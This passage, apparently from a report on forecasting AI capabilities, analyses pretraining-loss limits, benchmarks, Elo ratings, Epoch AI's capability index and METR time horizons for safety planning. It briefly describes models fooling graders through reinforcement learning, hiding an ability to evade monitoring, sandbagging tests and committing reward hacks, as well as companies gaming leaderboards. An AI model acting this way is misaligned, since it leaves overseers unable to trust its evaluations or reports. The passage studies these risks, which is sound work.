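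From the curve Kaplan published with his reply, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's was flat. A backlog at OpenAI can't explain a speed-up at Anthropic, but it could explain why OpenAI's break is so much sharper. The most reasonable forecast is probably between the two fitted lines, closer to the steep one for the next few months and less so after that. A safety team that must choose one should plan on the steep line, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late.

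### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary of the reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is Anthropic's capability index, which resembles Epoch AI's.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
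| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the index, with almost the same loss. Of these four models, GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but ranks third on the index. In the same summary, three Claude models have nearly equal losses, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, Claude 3.6 Sonnet 133 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.

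In the table, GPT-4.5 scores 10 points above GPT-4o, and neither had trained reasoning, so lower loss seems to have produced a better model. But that ratio of points to loss can't be extrapolated far. If every 0.028 drop in loss added 10 points, the pace at which loss has fallen since February 2026 would have added 56 points a year, more than three times the rate Epoch AI has measured on its index.

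A second drawback is that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves but not their levels. Kaplan could therefore publish Anthropic's curve without showing which company is ahead.

The third objection is that if a limit stopped companies from lowering their loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous than the progress the limit prevented. One plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards results. A model that fools its grader gets the same reward as one that did the work, and may learn to fool the grader again.

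Kaplan would jointly track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These quantities are much closer to the risks that safety frameworks address, but they are slower and harder to measure. The ability to evade monitoring is especially hard to measure because a model that has it may hide it. Kaplan also proposes that companies share their data, and says Anthropic will continue to work with outside evaluators who audit developers. According to oaoage, he calls the evidence preliminary and circumstantial and says there is not yet a reliable science of alignment, which is making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

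### How much progress a loss limit would leave

The size of the first drawback matters for policy, because a limit on loss would achieve almost nothing if almost all progress happened after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure how much progress does happen then, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and test.

The sample is 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion adjustable values. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on text and code newer than anything in its training data, corrected for differences between tokenisers, and fitted a formula of this kind:

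score on Epoch AI's index = constant + *a* × loss + *b* × release date

The coefficient *b*, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, so *b* was 52 percent of their yearly improvement (interval 35 to 75 percent). If this result holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

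Ivanov warns that the 6.9-point figure may not hold under a cap. Companies would move their best people and most of their computers to the work that was still legal, which could raise the figure to 10 or 12 points.

Kaplan's cases also suggest that 52 percent is too low for some periods. GPT-4o and o3 were released about eleven months apart, and the 22-point gap between them amounts to 24 points a year at a nearly fixed loss. The open-weight sample misses the jump that came with trained reasoning because all its models already had it. A cap on loss in May 2024 would hardly have slowed OpenAI over the following year, and a cap would do as little to slow progress from the next invention of that sort, if there is one.

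### Raising the number on purpose

A limit on how low a model's loss can go would give companies a reason to make their models look worse, whereas they usually game benchmarks to look better. A model with an artificially high loss could stay within the limit while being as capable as one outside it.

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of a model that can be extremely capable despite having infinite loss. The model never writes the letter "Z" because it gives zero probability to every token containing it. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one "Z" in the test text makes the loss infinite, which an auditor would notice at once.

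Less obvious tricks could be enough, because even small differences in loss matter. Suppose a company trains its model to give a probability of one in a million to certain harmless tokens that it would otherwise predict with near certainty, and that these make up 0.2% of the test text. Each adds 13.8 to the total loss, so the average loss rises by about 0.028, which is the whole difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Users might never notice the change.

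A model's tokeniser affects its loss per token, even when nobody intends to cheat. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, and the negative log probabilities add up to 120 for each. If one model's tokeniser splits the passage into 130 tokens, its loss is 0.92 per token. If the other's splits it into 160, its loss is 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that ignored this difference would bind Anthropic first. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is not difficult, and they are right about the arithmetic, since dividing the total by the number of characters gives both models the same result. But agreement is harder to reach when the first public version of a rule happens to favour its proposer.

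The choice of text raises a similar problem. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected that researchers usually report one perplexity for a mixture of many kinds of writing, and built *Paloma*, a benchmark that separates 546 of them. A company could make its models better at predicting code but not poetry, or the reverse. OpenAI's test set is all code, and critics worried that recent models do well on it because companies now train more heavily on code. Ivanov found that the kind of text made little difference among the open-weight models. Losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection rose and fell together, though losses on individual datasets agreed less closely.

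Changes in training method are harder to judge. Larsen and colleagues consider a company that trains its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, instead of predicting the next token. The models' next-token loss would get worse for a legitimate reason, and it would be hard to tell whether the company was gaming the limit. They suggest that auditors read the training programs and data, and briefly train the model further to bring out any predictive ability the company has hidden. These checks would make loss, otherwise an inexpensive unit, considerably more expensive to use.

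How serious these problems are depends on how loss compares with other measures. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game. These claims can both be true. A secret test set held by a third party would stop the crudest sabotage, and Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could build a shared one fairly easily.

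### Whether a limit is worth having anyway

Larsen and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants it to slow down. They analyse a simple version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies agree not to train models with lower loss for at least the next few months, and conclude that it "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals".

They take the gap after pretraining seriously. They think today's base models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and that such an AI could then most likely build smarter ones despite the limit. In their view, this shows that the limit is incomplete rather than harmful. They respond similarly to the concern about gaming, arguing that an imperfect standard would give companies and auditors something to amend, and they expect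 someone to notice the worst abuses.

They worry more about what they call overhang. A limit on loss does not stop researchers from discovering better training methods, so unused discoveries would pile up. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a year under the limit, a company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could immediately train as if they had three times the computing power. Progress would then come in one large step, leaving less time to react than a gradual rise would.

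Larsen and colleagues reply that a delay is still worthwhile unless the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the delay did good. They add that a limit might not end in a sudden jump, because governments or companies could lift it gradually. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better training methods. Stein-Perlman prefers limits on computing power, or a mandatory wait before companies use new models, and thinks that restricting which models a company may create is a poor way to slow progress.

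The case for a loss limit therefore depends on whether it would supplement other measures or replace them. As a supplement, it would delay progress somewhat, perhaps preventing as much as half of the progress it aims to stop. It would be harmful if governments adopted it and then considered the matter settled. Larsen and colleagues think this is less likely than the opposite, in which agreeing on a first standard makes a second one easier to negotiate.

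### Which abilities appear at which loss

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the most basic objection on the day OpenAI published its chart. He wrote, in a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. If nobody could say beforehand what a model with a loss of 0.80 could do, a forecast of 0.70 gives little information about danger.

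The arithmetic of long tasks helps explain why such predictions fail. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task in 0.5 percent of attempts. This rises to 61 percent at 99 percent accuracy per step, and 95 percent at 99.9 percent. As the average error per step falls, the success rate stays near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off. To predict where the climb begins, a forecaster needs to know how many steps the task has and how reliably the model must perform each one, and can't get either from an average over millions of tokens of code.

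Once some models have begun to succeed at a task, forecasters can make better predictions by plotting success against loss for existing models and extending the curve a little. This works best among base models with similar training, and much less well once companies add different amounts of reinforcement learning, as the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 shows. It also works only for tasks that somebody has thought to test, and the capabilities that worry Pachocki most are those that nobody is testing for.

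Pachocki's proposal can withstand the objection because it doesn't depend on knowing which abilities appear at which loss. He claims that surprising abilities follow as loss falls, so developers should stop at intervals to look for them. The objection does rule out using loss as a proxy for a specific capability threshold, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. It also leaves the position of each stop arbitrary. The loss window of 0.68 to 0.70 comes from extending a recent trend, and OpenAI has not identified an ability that begins there.

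### Loss and the four tests

Loss does badly on the first test because it doesn't track any of the thresholds in the companies' frameworks. The threshold for automated AI research is the most closely related to loss, since better pretraining is part of AI progress, but a company could meet it through reinforcement learning without lowering its pretraining loss.

Pretraining loss has an excellent range because models can keep improving for years without reaching its floor, and testers never have to write harder questions. Near the floor, however, a tiny fall in loss might represent a large gain in ability, and nobody will know in advance when models are near it.

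How well pretraining loss resists gaming depends on how it is used. A company has little reason to distort a loss that it uses only for its own planning. Once the loss is subject to a limit, small distortions benefit the company, and only auditors with access to the training programs and data could rule them out.

The only reason to use loss is that it gives lead time. Suppose a company plans three months of pretraining, followed by two months of reinforcement learning and testing. It can use a scaling law to estimate the final loss before the run starts, five months before anyone could use the finished model, and refine that estimate every day from the measured loss. The safety team could use those months to prepare harder tests, hire specialists or secure the building where the company will store the model. People outside the company get this warning only if the company chooses to publish.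 For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, but the public didn't learn its loss until November 2026.

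## Forecasting benchmark scores, Elo ratings and capability indices

Outsiders could test GPT-4 as soon as they had access to it, long before they learned its loss. Most public forecasts therefore use results from tests of finished models. Testers express these results as a number in three main ways. A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right, an Elo rating summarises its wins and losses against other models, and a capability index combines its scores on many benchmarks.

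### How a benchmark wears out

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. When researchers published the test in 2020, the best model scored 43.9 percent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in March 2023, so the record had risen by about 17 points a year. Extending that trend for one more year gives an impossible forecast of 103 percent.

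The practical ceiling is about 93 percent, even for a model that knew every subject perfectly, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. A model that scored much higher would probably have memorised the key, including its errors. GPT-4 was already within 7 points of this ceiling, so the scores of more capable successors could differ by at most 7 points, however much their abilities differed.

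FrontierMath, a set of Epoch AI problems that can take specialist mathematicians hours or days, went through the same cycle faster. The best models solved 2 percent of the problems in late 2024 and 94 percent by September 2026, far sooner than most forecasters expected. At first, forecasters had almost no trend to extend. Two percent of 300 problems is only six, and a model that solved three might have been much weaker or just unlucky. By the end, the test was nearly too easy to rank the best models.

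*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) states that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of release. Forecasts in benchmark points therefore work best over short periods, while the leading models score in the middle of the range. If a threshold is three years away, the benchmark that would show a model crossing it may not exist yet.

### Scores that rise faster than ability

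Benchmark scores can also rise without a matching rise in ability. One cause is contamination, where test questions and answers end up in the training data. Developers collect text from the public web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions, so a model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers can filter out exact copies, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find. Keeping the questions secret helps, though a company still sees them if its model is tested on its own servers.

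Training to the test is harder to rule out because it doesn't require leaked answers. A company can train its model on thousands of practice problems written in the style of a popular benchmark, and the model will improve more at that style of problem than at the wider skill.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this in benchmarks released since 2024. They compared nine benchmarks for which a leading developer had published a score with ten for which none had. Models looked more capable on the first group, by the equivalent of two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps just as large, so the difference may be due to chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because a comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss a real effect of that size, and a company can train towards a test without publishing its score.

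Even a score obtained honestly may measure something narrower than the benchmark's name suggests. SWE-bench gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and counts the model's code change as correct if the project's automated tests pass. METR found in 2026 that maintainers would not merge many of the passing changes into their projects. A change can pass the tests but be badly written or break something the tests do not cover.

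Suppose a model passes the tests on 80 percent of problems and maintainers would accept half of its passing changes, so it does usable work on 40 percent of problems. If its successor also passes 80 percent but maintainers would accept 90 percent of those changes, the usable share rises to 72 percent. A forecaster watching the benchmark would see no progress, even though usable work had nearly doubled.

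### How an Elo rating works

Chess players have long used a scale that doesn't need an answer key. Arpad Elo's rating system gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts who will win:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

*R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to the power of −0.25 is 0.56, so A's chance of winning is 1 / 1.56, or 64 percent.

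| Lead in Elo points | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The Elo formula is a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use for paired comparisons. That model gives each player a strength *s*, and A's chance of beating B is *s*_A / (*s*_A + *s*_B). Setting each rating to 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength gives the Elo formula. Doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of winning against every opponent and adds about 120 points to its rating.

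Strength has a true zero, so ratios of strength are meaningful, whereas only differences between Elo ratings are. But these ratios describe the odds of winning, so a model with twice another's strength at programming is not necessarily twice as good a programmer.

Chatbot Arena, a public website launched in 2023, applies this method to language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site first used Elo's original method, which adjusts ratings after each contest, and later switched to fitting Bradley-Terry strengths to all the votes at once. The fit can rank models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of other comparisons links them. If model A usually beats model B and model B usually beats model C, the fit predicts that A will beat C.

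A lead in Elo points can look larger than the difference in win rate it represents. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) describes a leaderboard for building interactive three-dimensional scenes, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 1,204. On the usual Elo scale, Fable's 67-point lead means it beats Sonnet about 60 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable and 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet. The nearest ends of these intervals imply a win rate of 52 percent, and the farthest ends imply 67 percent.

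### A scale that moves with its players

Elo ratings measure how a model compares with its rivals, so they can miss progress that all the rivals share. Suppose the two best models are 100 points apart, and a year later each has a successor that would beat it 91 percent of the time. The successors are also 100 points apart, and if voters no longer see the old models, the votes contain no evidence of the improvement. The leaderboard operator can compare ratings across the two years only by keeping some old models in the voting.

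*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had quietly stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Removing models can weaken or break the chain of contests between old and new ones, which makes the ratings less reliable even if every vote is honest.

A forecast that some model will reach a rating of 1,600 by 2028 is therefore partly a forecast about how the operator will run the site. A forecaster can avoid this problem by naming a fixed opponent, for example by predicting that some model will beat GPT-5 in 95 percent of votes, a lead of about 510 points. But a fixed opponent brings back the ceiling, because once new models win 99 percent of the time, distinguishing them takes a very large number of votes.

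### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues combined records of about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Among the models tested between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

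Publishing only the best of many results inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating includes some random error. If a company enters 27 identical models and each rating has a standard error of 11 points, which is typical of the intervals in the study, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 22 points above the models' true level on average. If the versions differ, the company also gains by finding the one that suits the site's voters best.

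To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different release candidates of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. These gaps are within the margins of error, so a company that can discard the lower score can move up the ranking through noise alone.

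Companies can also use data from Arena to learn what its voters like. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of this data, while less than a third had gone to 83 open-weight models combined. Singh and colleagues trained models on different shares of Arena data, keeping the total training budget fixed. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the win rate on a test of similar prompts from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, a gain of about 200 Elo points against the same opponent. The models improved little on other tasks.

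Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge that their experience with it prompted the study. This gives them a reason to look for faults, but the experiment with identical models is simple and its logic doesn't depend on who runs it. The researchers recommend that the site publish every result and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

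### Why popular answers say little about danger

Even on a perfectly run leaderboard, ratings would measure which answers people prefer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such ratings reflect how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. For example, few visitors ask for a plan to break into a company's network, and even fewer could judge whether the plan would work.

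Votes can raise a model's rating for having weaker safeguards, even when it is no more capable. Suppose two models are equally able to help with a dangerous experiment, but one refuses and the other answers politely and in detail. A visitor who wanted the answer will vote for the second model, and its rating will rise. If both models refuse, the vote depends on which refusal reads better. Either way, the rating doesn't measure how much the models could help with the experiment.

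This is a weakness of votes more than of Elo's formula. A laboratory could have one model attack a computer network while another defends it, count a break-in as a win for the attacker, and rate models by the results. Winning such a contest would be close to the ability that matters for a cyberattack threshold. The ratings would still depend on the defenders, so a safety team would need some defenders that resemble the systems it wants to protect.

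### From many benchmarks to one number

Epoch AI's index extends the same mathematics to ordinary benchmarks by putting a benchmark in the opponent's place. If a model scores *p* on a benchmark, the odds of a right answer are *p* / (1 − *p*). The index assumes that the natural logarithm of these odds depends on how far the model's capability *C* lies above the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α(*C* − *D*)

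Solving for *p* gives the formula for the score:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))) = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. If every benchmark had the same slope, the formula would be the Elo formula in different units.

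Education researchers developed this approach, called item response theory, to compare students who had taken different exams. They usually apply it to individual questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks, because developers often publish a total score without the results for each question. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark in half would roughly double its influence on the index, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

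The formula shows why one benchmark can't measure progress for long. The table uses a slope of 1 and two benchmarks, with difficulties of 0 and 4.

| Model's capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

A model that improves from 2 to 4 gains 38 percentage points on the harder benchmark but only 10 on the easier one, where a few faulty questions could hide much of the gain.

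Putting both benchmarks on one scale requires testing the same models on both. A model that scores 88 percent on the easier benchmark is 2 units above it. If the same model scores 12 percent on the harder benchmark, it is 2 units below that one, so the benchmarks are 4 units apart. A later model that is tested only on the harder benchmark and scores 50 percent is then 4 units above the easier one. Ho and colleagues made many such links at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores that testing every model on every benchmark would produce.

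Slopes differ a great deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which tests models on machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index, but a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that takes about two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one on ARC-AGI. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would think progress had been sudden, even though the same models improved gradually on WeirdML.

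The scores determine only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so Epoch AI was free to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The 2025 paper put them at 1.81 and 2.65, so one of its units equals about 24 index points.

### Current readings

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, fitted to record-setting models released up to June, gave a forecast of 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent prediction interval from about 164 to 174. The record was six points above the central forecast, or about five months of progress at that pace, so the trend would have reached 174 in April 2027.

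One reading at the top of the interval doesn't show that progress has sped up, since about one reading in twenty should land above the interval by chance. But a company that had promised new safeguards at 174 would have had to deliver them five months sooner than the central forecast implied. Safety teams should plan on the upper edge of such an interval, as with the steep line for loss.

The timing of past changes in pace is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, using data from December 2021 onward, estimated a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The later analysis found a rise from 6 to 14 points a year and dated it to September 2024. Both found that the pace roughly doubled, but their dates for the change differ by about five months.

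### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

Epoch AI's claim that its scale is linear depends on the S-shaped curve. On that curve, the steps from 50 to 73 percent, 73 to 88 and 88 to 95 are equal. On a straight line, their sizes would be 23, 15 and 7. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, and it fitted the scores about as well as the curve did. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the step from 88 to 95 is as large as the step from 50 to 73.

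Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test, and IQ has the same problem. Test makers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve, so the 15 points from 85 to 100 count as equal to the 15 from 130 to 145 only by convention. Nobody has measured intelligence separately and found those two gaps to be the same size.

In 2026 critics of the index added that its steps also depend on which benchmarks people choose to build. Benchmark makers want to separate current models, so they add questions on which those models differ. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models practise in training. If the mix of tests shifts towards what new models do best, the index can rise faster even though average progress across all skills has not sped up.

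The fit can separate improvements in models from changes in benchmarks only under the assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, shifted along the scale and stretched by different amounts. Without that assumption, many different scales fit the same scores. These scales rank the models in the same order but differ in how far apart they place them.

Supporters of the index can reply that its ranking of models and broad trend hold despite these objections. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The median pace of improvement was 0.54 of the paper's units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set, and 95 percent fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also made little difference. Critics accept much of this, since a chart of the models' ranks looks much like a chart of their scores.

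However, random removal can't detect a bias that most of the benchmarks share. If three-quarters of them favour reasoning models, so will most random selections. A better check is to follow one unchanged test over the whole period. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 speed-up in three measures and found it in time horizons and a combined mathematics index, but not in WeirdML. The mathematics index also draws heavily on newer tests, so it may share the bias. WeirdML is only one benchmark, and its shallow slope makes a change of pace harder to see, so the question is still open.

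The choice of scale matters more for longer forecasts. Suppose the index rises from 150 to 164 in a year. Squaring every score would keep the models in the same order and, as far as anyone knows, give an equally valid scale. A straight line on the original scale reaches 178 after another year, and one on the squared scale reaches the equivalent of 177. Three years ahead, the forecasts are 206 and 200, a gap of about five months of progress at the original rate. A stronger distortion would separate the forecasts sooner, but any smooth rescaling is nearly linear over a short enough range, so short-term forecasts would still be close.

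The order of models is still enough to judge whether one has passed 180. But the fivefold research threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose depends on a claim that progress is five times faster, which assumes that steps at the top of the index are as large as those lower down. A new set of benchmarks could then trigger or delay the threshold even if models kept improving at the same rate.

### Applying the four tests

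A benchmark score can track a risk threshold closely if the benchmark resembles the dangerous task, as attacking the simulated corporate network resembles a real cyberattack. An index covers a broader range of tasks but tracks a specific threshold less closely. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

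The opposite error, letting a dangerous model through because its index score is low, is more serious. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field. A model built for designing viruses, for example, might do badly at mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so a rule based on the index would let it through. Ordinary models also have uneven abilities, though the differences are smaller. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models were better at programming than their overall capability predicted, and worse at working out where a photograph was taken.

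An index for a single field reduces this problem. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to make one by keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and refitting only the models' capabilities to scores from that field. The scale sets GPT-5 at 150 in every field. A model that scores 160 in one field and 155 in another is therefore further ahead of GPT-5 in the first, if points are comparable across fields, but it isn't necessarily better at the first than at the second.

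Single benchmarks cover the shortest range of capability of the three units. Near the top of a test, small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. On ARC-AGI, going from 50 to 51 percent is worth 0.2 index points, while going from 98 to 99 percent is worth 3.3, or almost three months of progress. One mislabelled question in a hundred could account for that last percentage point. An index has no maximum, but it depends on a supply of harder benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that scored above 90 percent on nearly every test would have no index score until someone built harder tests. Elo ratings have no maximum either, but they stop separating models once voters can no longer tell which answer is better.

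An index is the hardest of the three measures to inflate, because a company that trains towards one benchmark changes only one of many scores. Epoch AI also runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which limits how much companies gain by publishing only their best scores. An index offers less protection against sandbagging, since a model that recognises tests could deliberately do badly on every benchmark, just as it could deliberately lose the votes that determine Elo ratings.

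Benchmarks give the earliest warning because a company can run them on an unfinished model in an afternoon and repeat them weekly during training. An Elo rating takes longer because people have to vote, and a capability index score needs results from several benchmarks. Outsiders usually have to wait for the model's release before they can get any of these measurements.

Detecting a change in the trend takes even longer. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress, and their method detected it within two to three months when the speed-up affected every model and the data were moderately noisy. In simulations with no speed-up, the method raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. During the investigation, a safety team could begin preparing safeguards that it can easily cancel if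 the alarm is false.

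## Forecasting task time horizons

An index score of 174 ranks a model above its rivals but doesn't describe any work the model can do. Time horizons tie a similar scale to a familiar measure, the working time of a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the resulting chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development.

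### How METR calculates a horizon

METR begins with tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 2025 collection had 170 tasks and a later version had 228, with lengths from about a second to 30 hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes, and making a financial testing tool run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

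To get these times, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as 2 hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable timings for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

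The model then attempts every task, currently six times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at a level that people reached. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the model gets the score without doing the work, and correct the results.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

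Here *t* is the task's length and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI's index uses. The fit estimates *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50 percent, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β describes how steeply the chance of success falls with each doubling of task length.

A model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would have these chances:

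| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 8 hours | 65% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 35% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 2.3 doublings, a factor of about 5, so the model's 80 percent horizon is 16 ÷ 5, or about 3 hours. That ratio is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50 percent ones. But a second model with the same 16-hour 50 percent horizon and a slope of 1 would have an 80 percent horizon of about 6 hours, so a reader who saw only the 50 percent horizons would not know that the second model is much more reliable.

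The threshold determines which point on the curve to use. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs high reliability, and the same formula gives the first model a 99 percent horizon of only 5 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. A criminal who can try repeatedly might settle for one success in ten. The formula gives a 10 percent horizon of about 200 hours, but that is far longer than any task anyone has timed.

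### Common misreadings

A 16-hour horizon means that the tasks would take a person 16 hours, not that a model works alone for that long. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's contractors come to each task without knowing the project, like new hires, so a 16-hour time horizon doesn't mean that the model can do two days of an experienced employee's work. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real jobs from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor 16 hours might therefore take a maintainer about one to three hours.

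No one can convert hours into a share of jobs either, because most jobs involve other people, prior context and results that no program can score. A long task is also more than a set of short ones. METR would count solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work splits easily into independent pieces.

The 50 percent is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore have got it through about two-thirds of them, whereas if every attempt were like a coin toss, ten attempts at a task would almost certainly include a success. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. All of a model's attempts at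 a task ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. A criminal who relies on repeated attempts will therefore do worse than the curve implies.

### The trend and the latest readings

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a time horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 reached 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons and found that they doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240 days. Fitting only the seven models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days. That was too few models to establish a new trend, but later models kept up the faster pace, with horizons doubling about every four months. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year if it doubles every seven months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every four.

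In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the time horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. The best measured model then had a time horizon of about 5 hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by December, but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure it.

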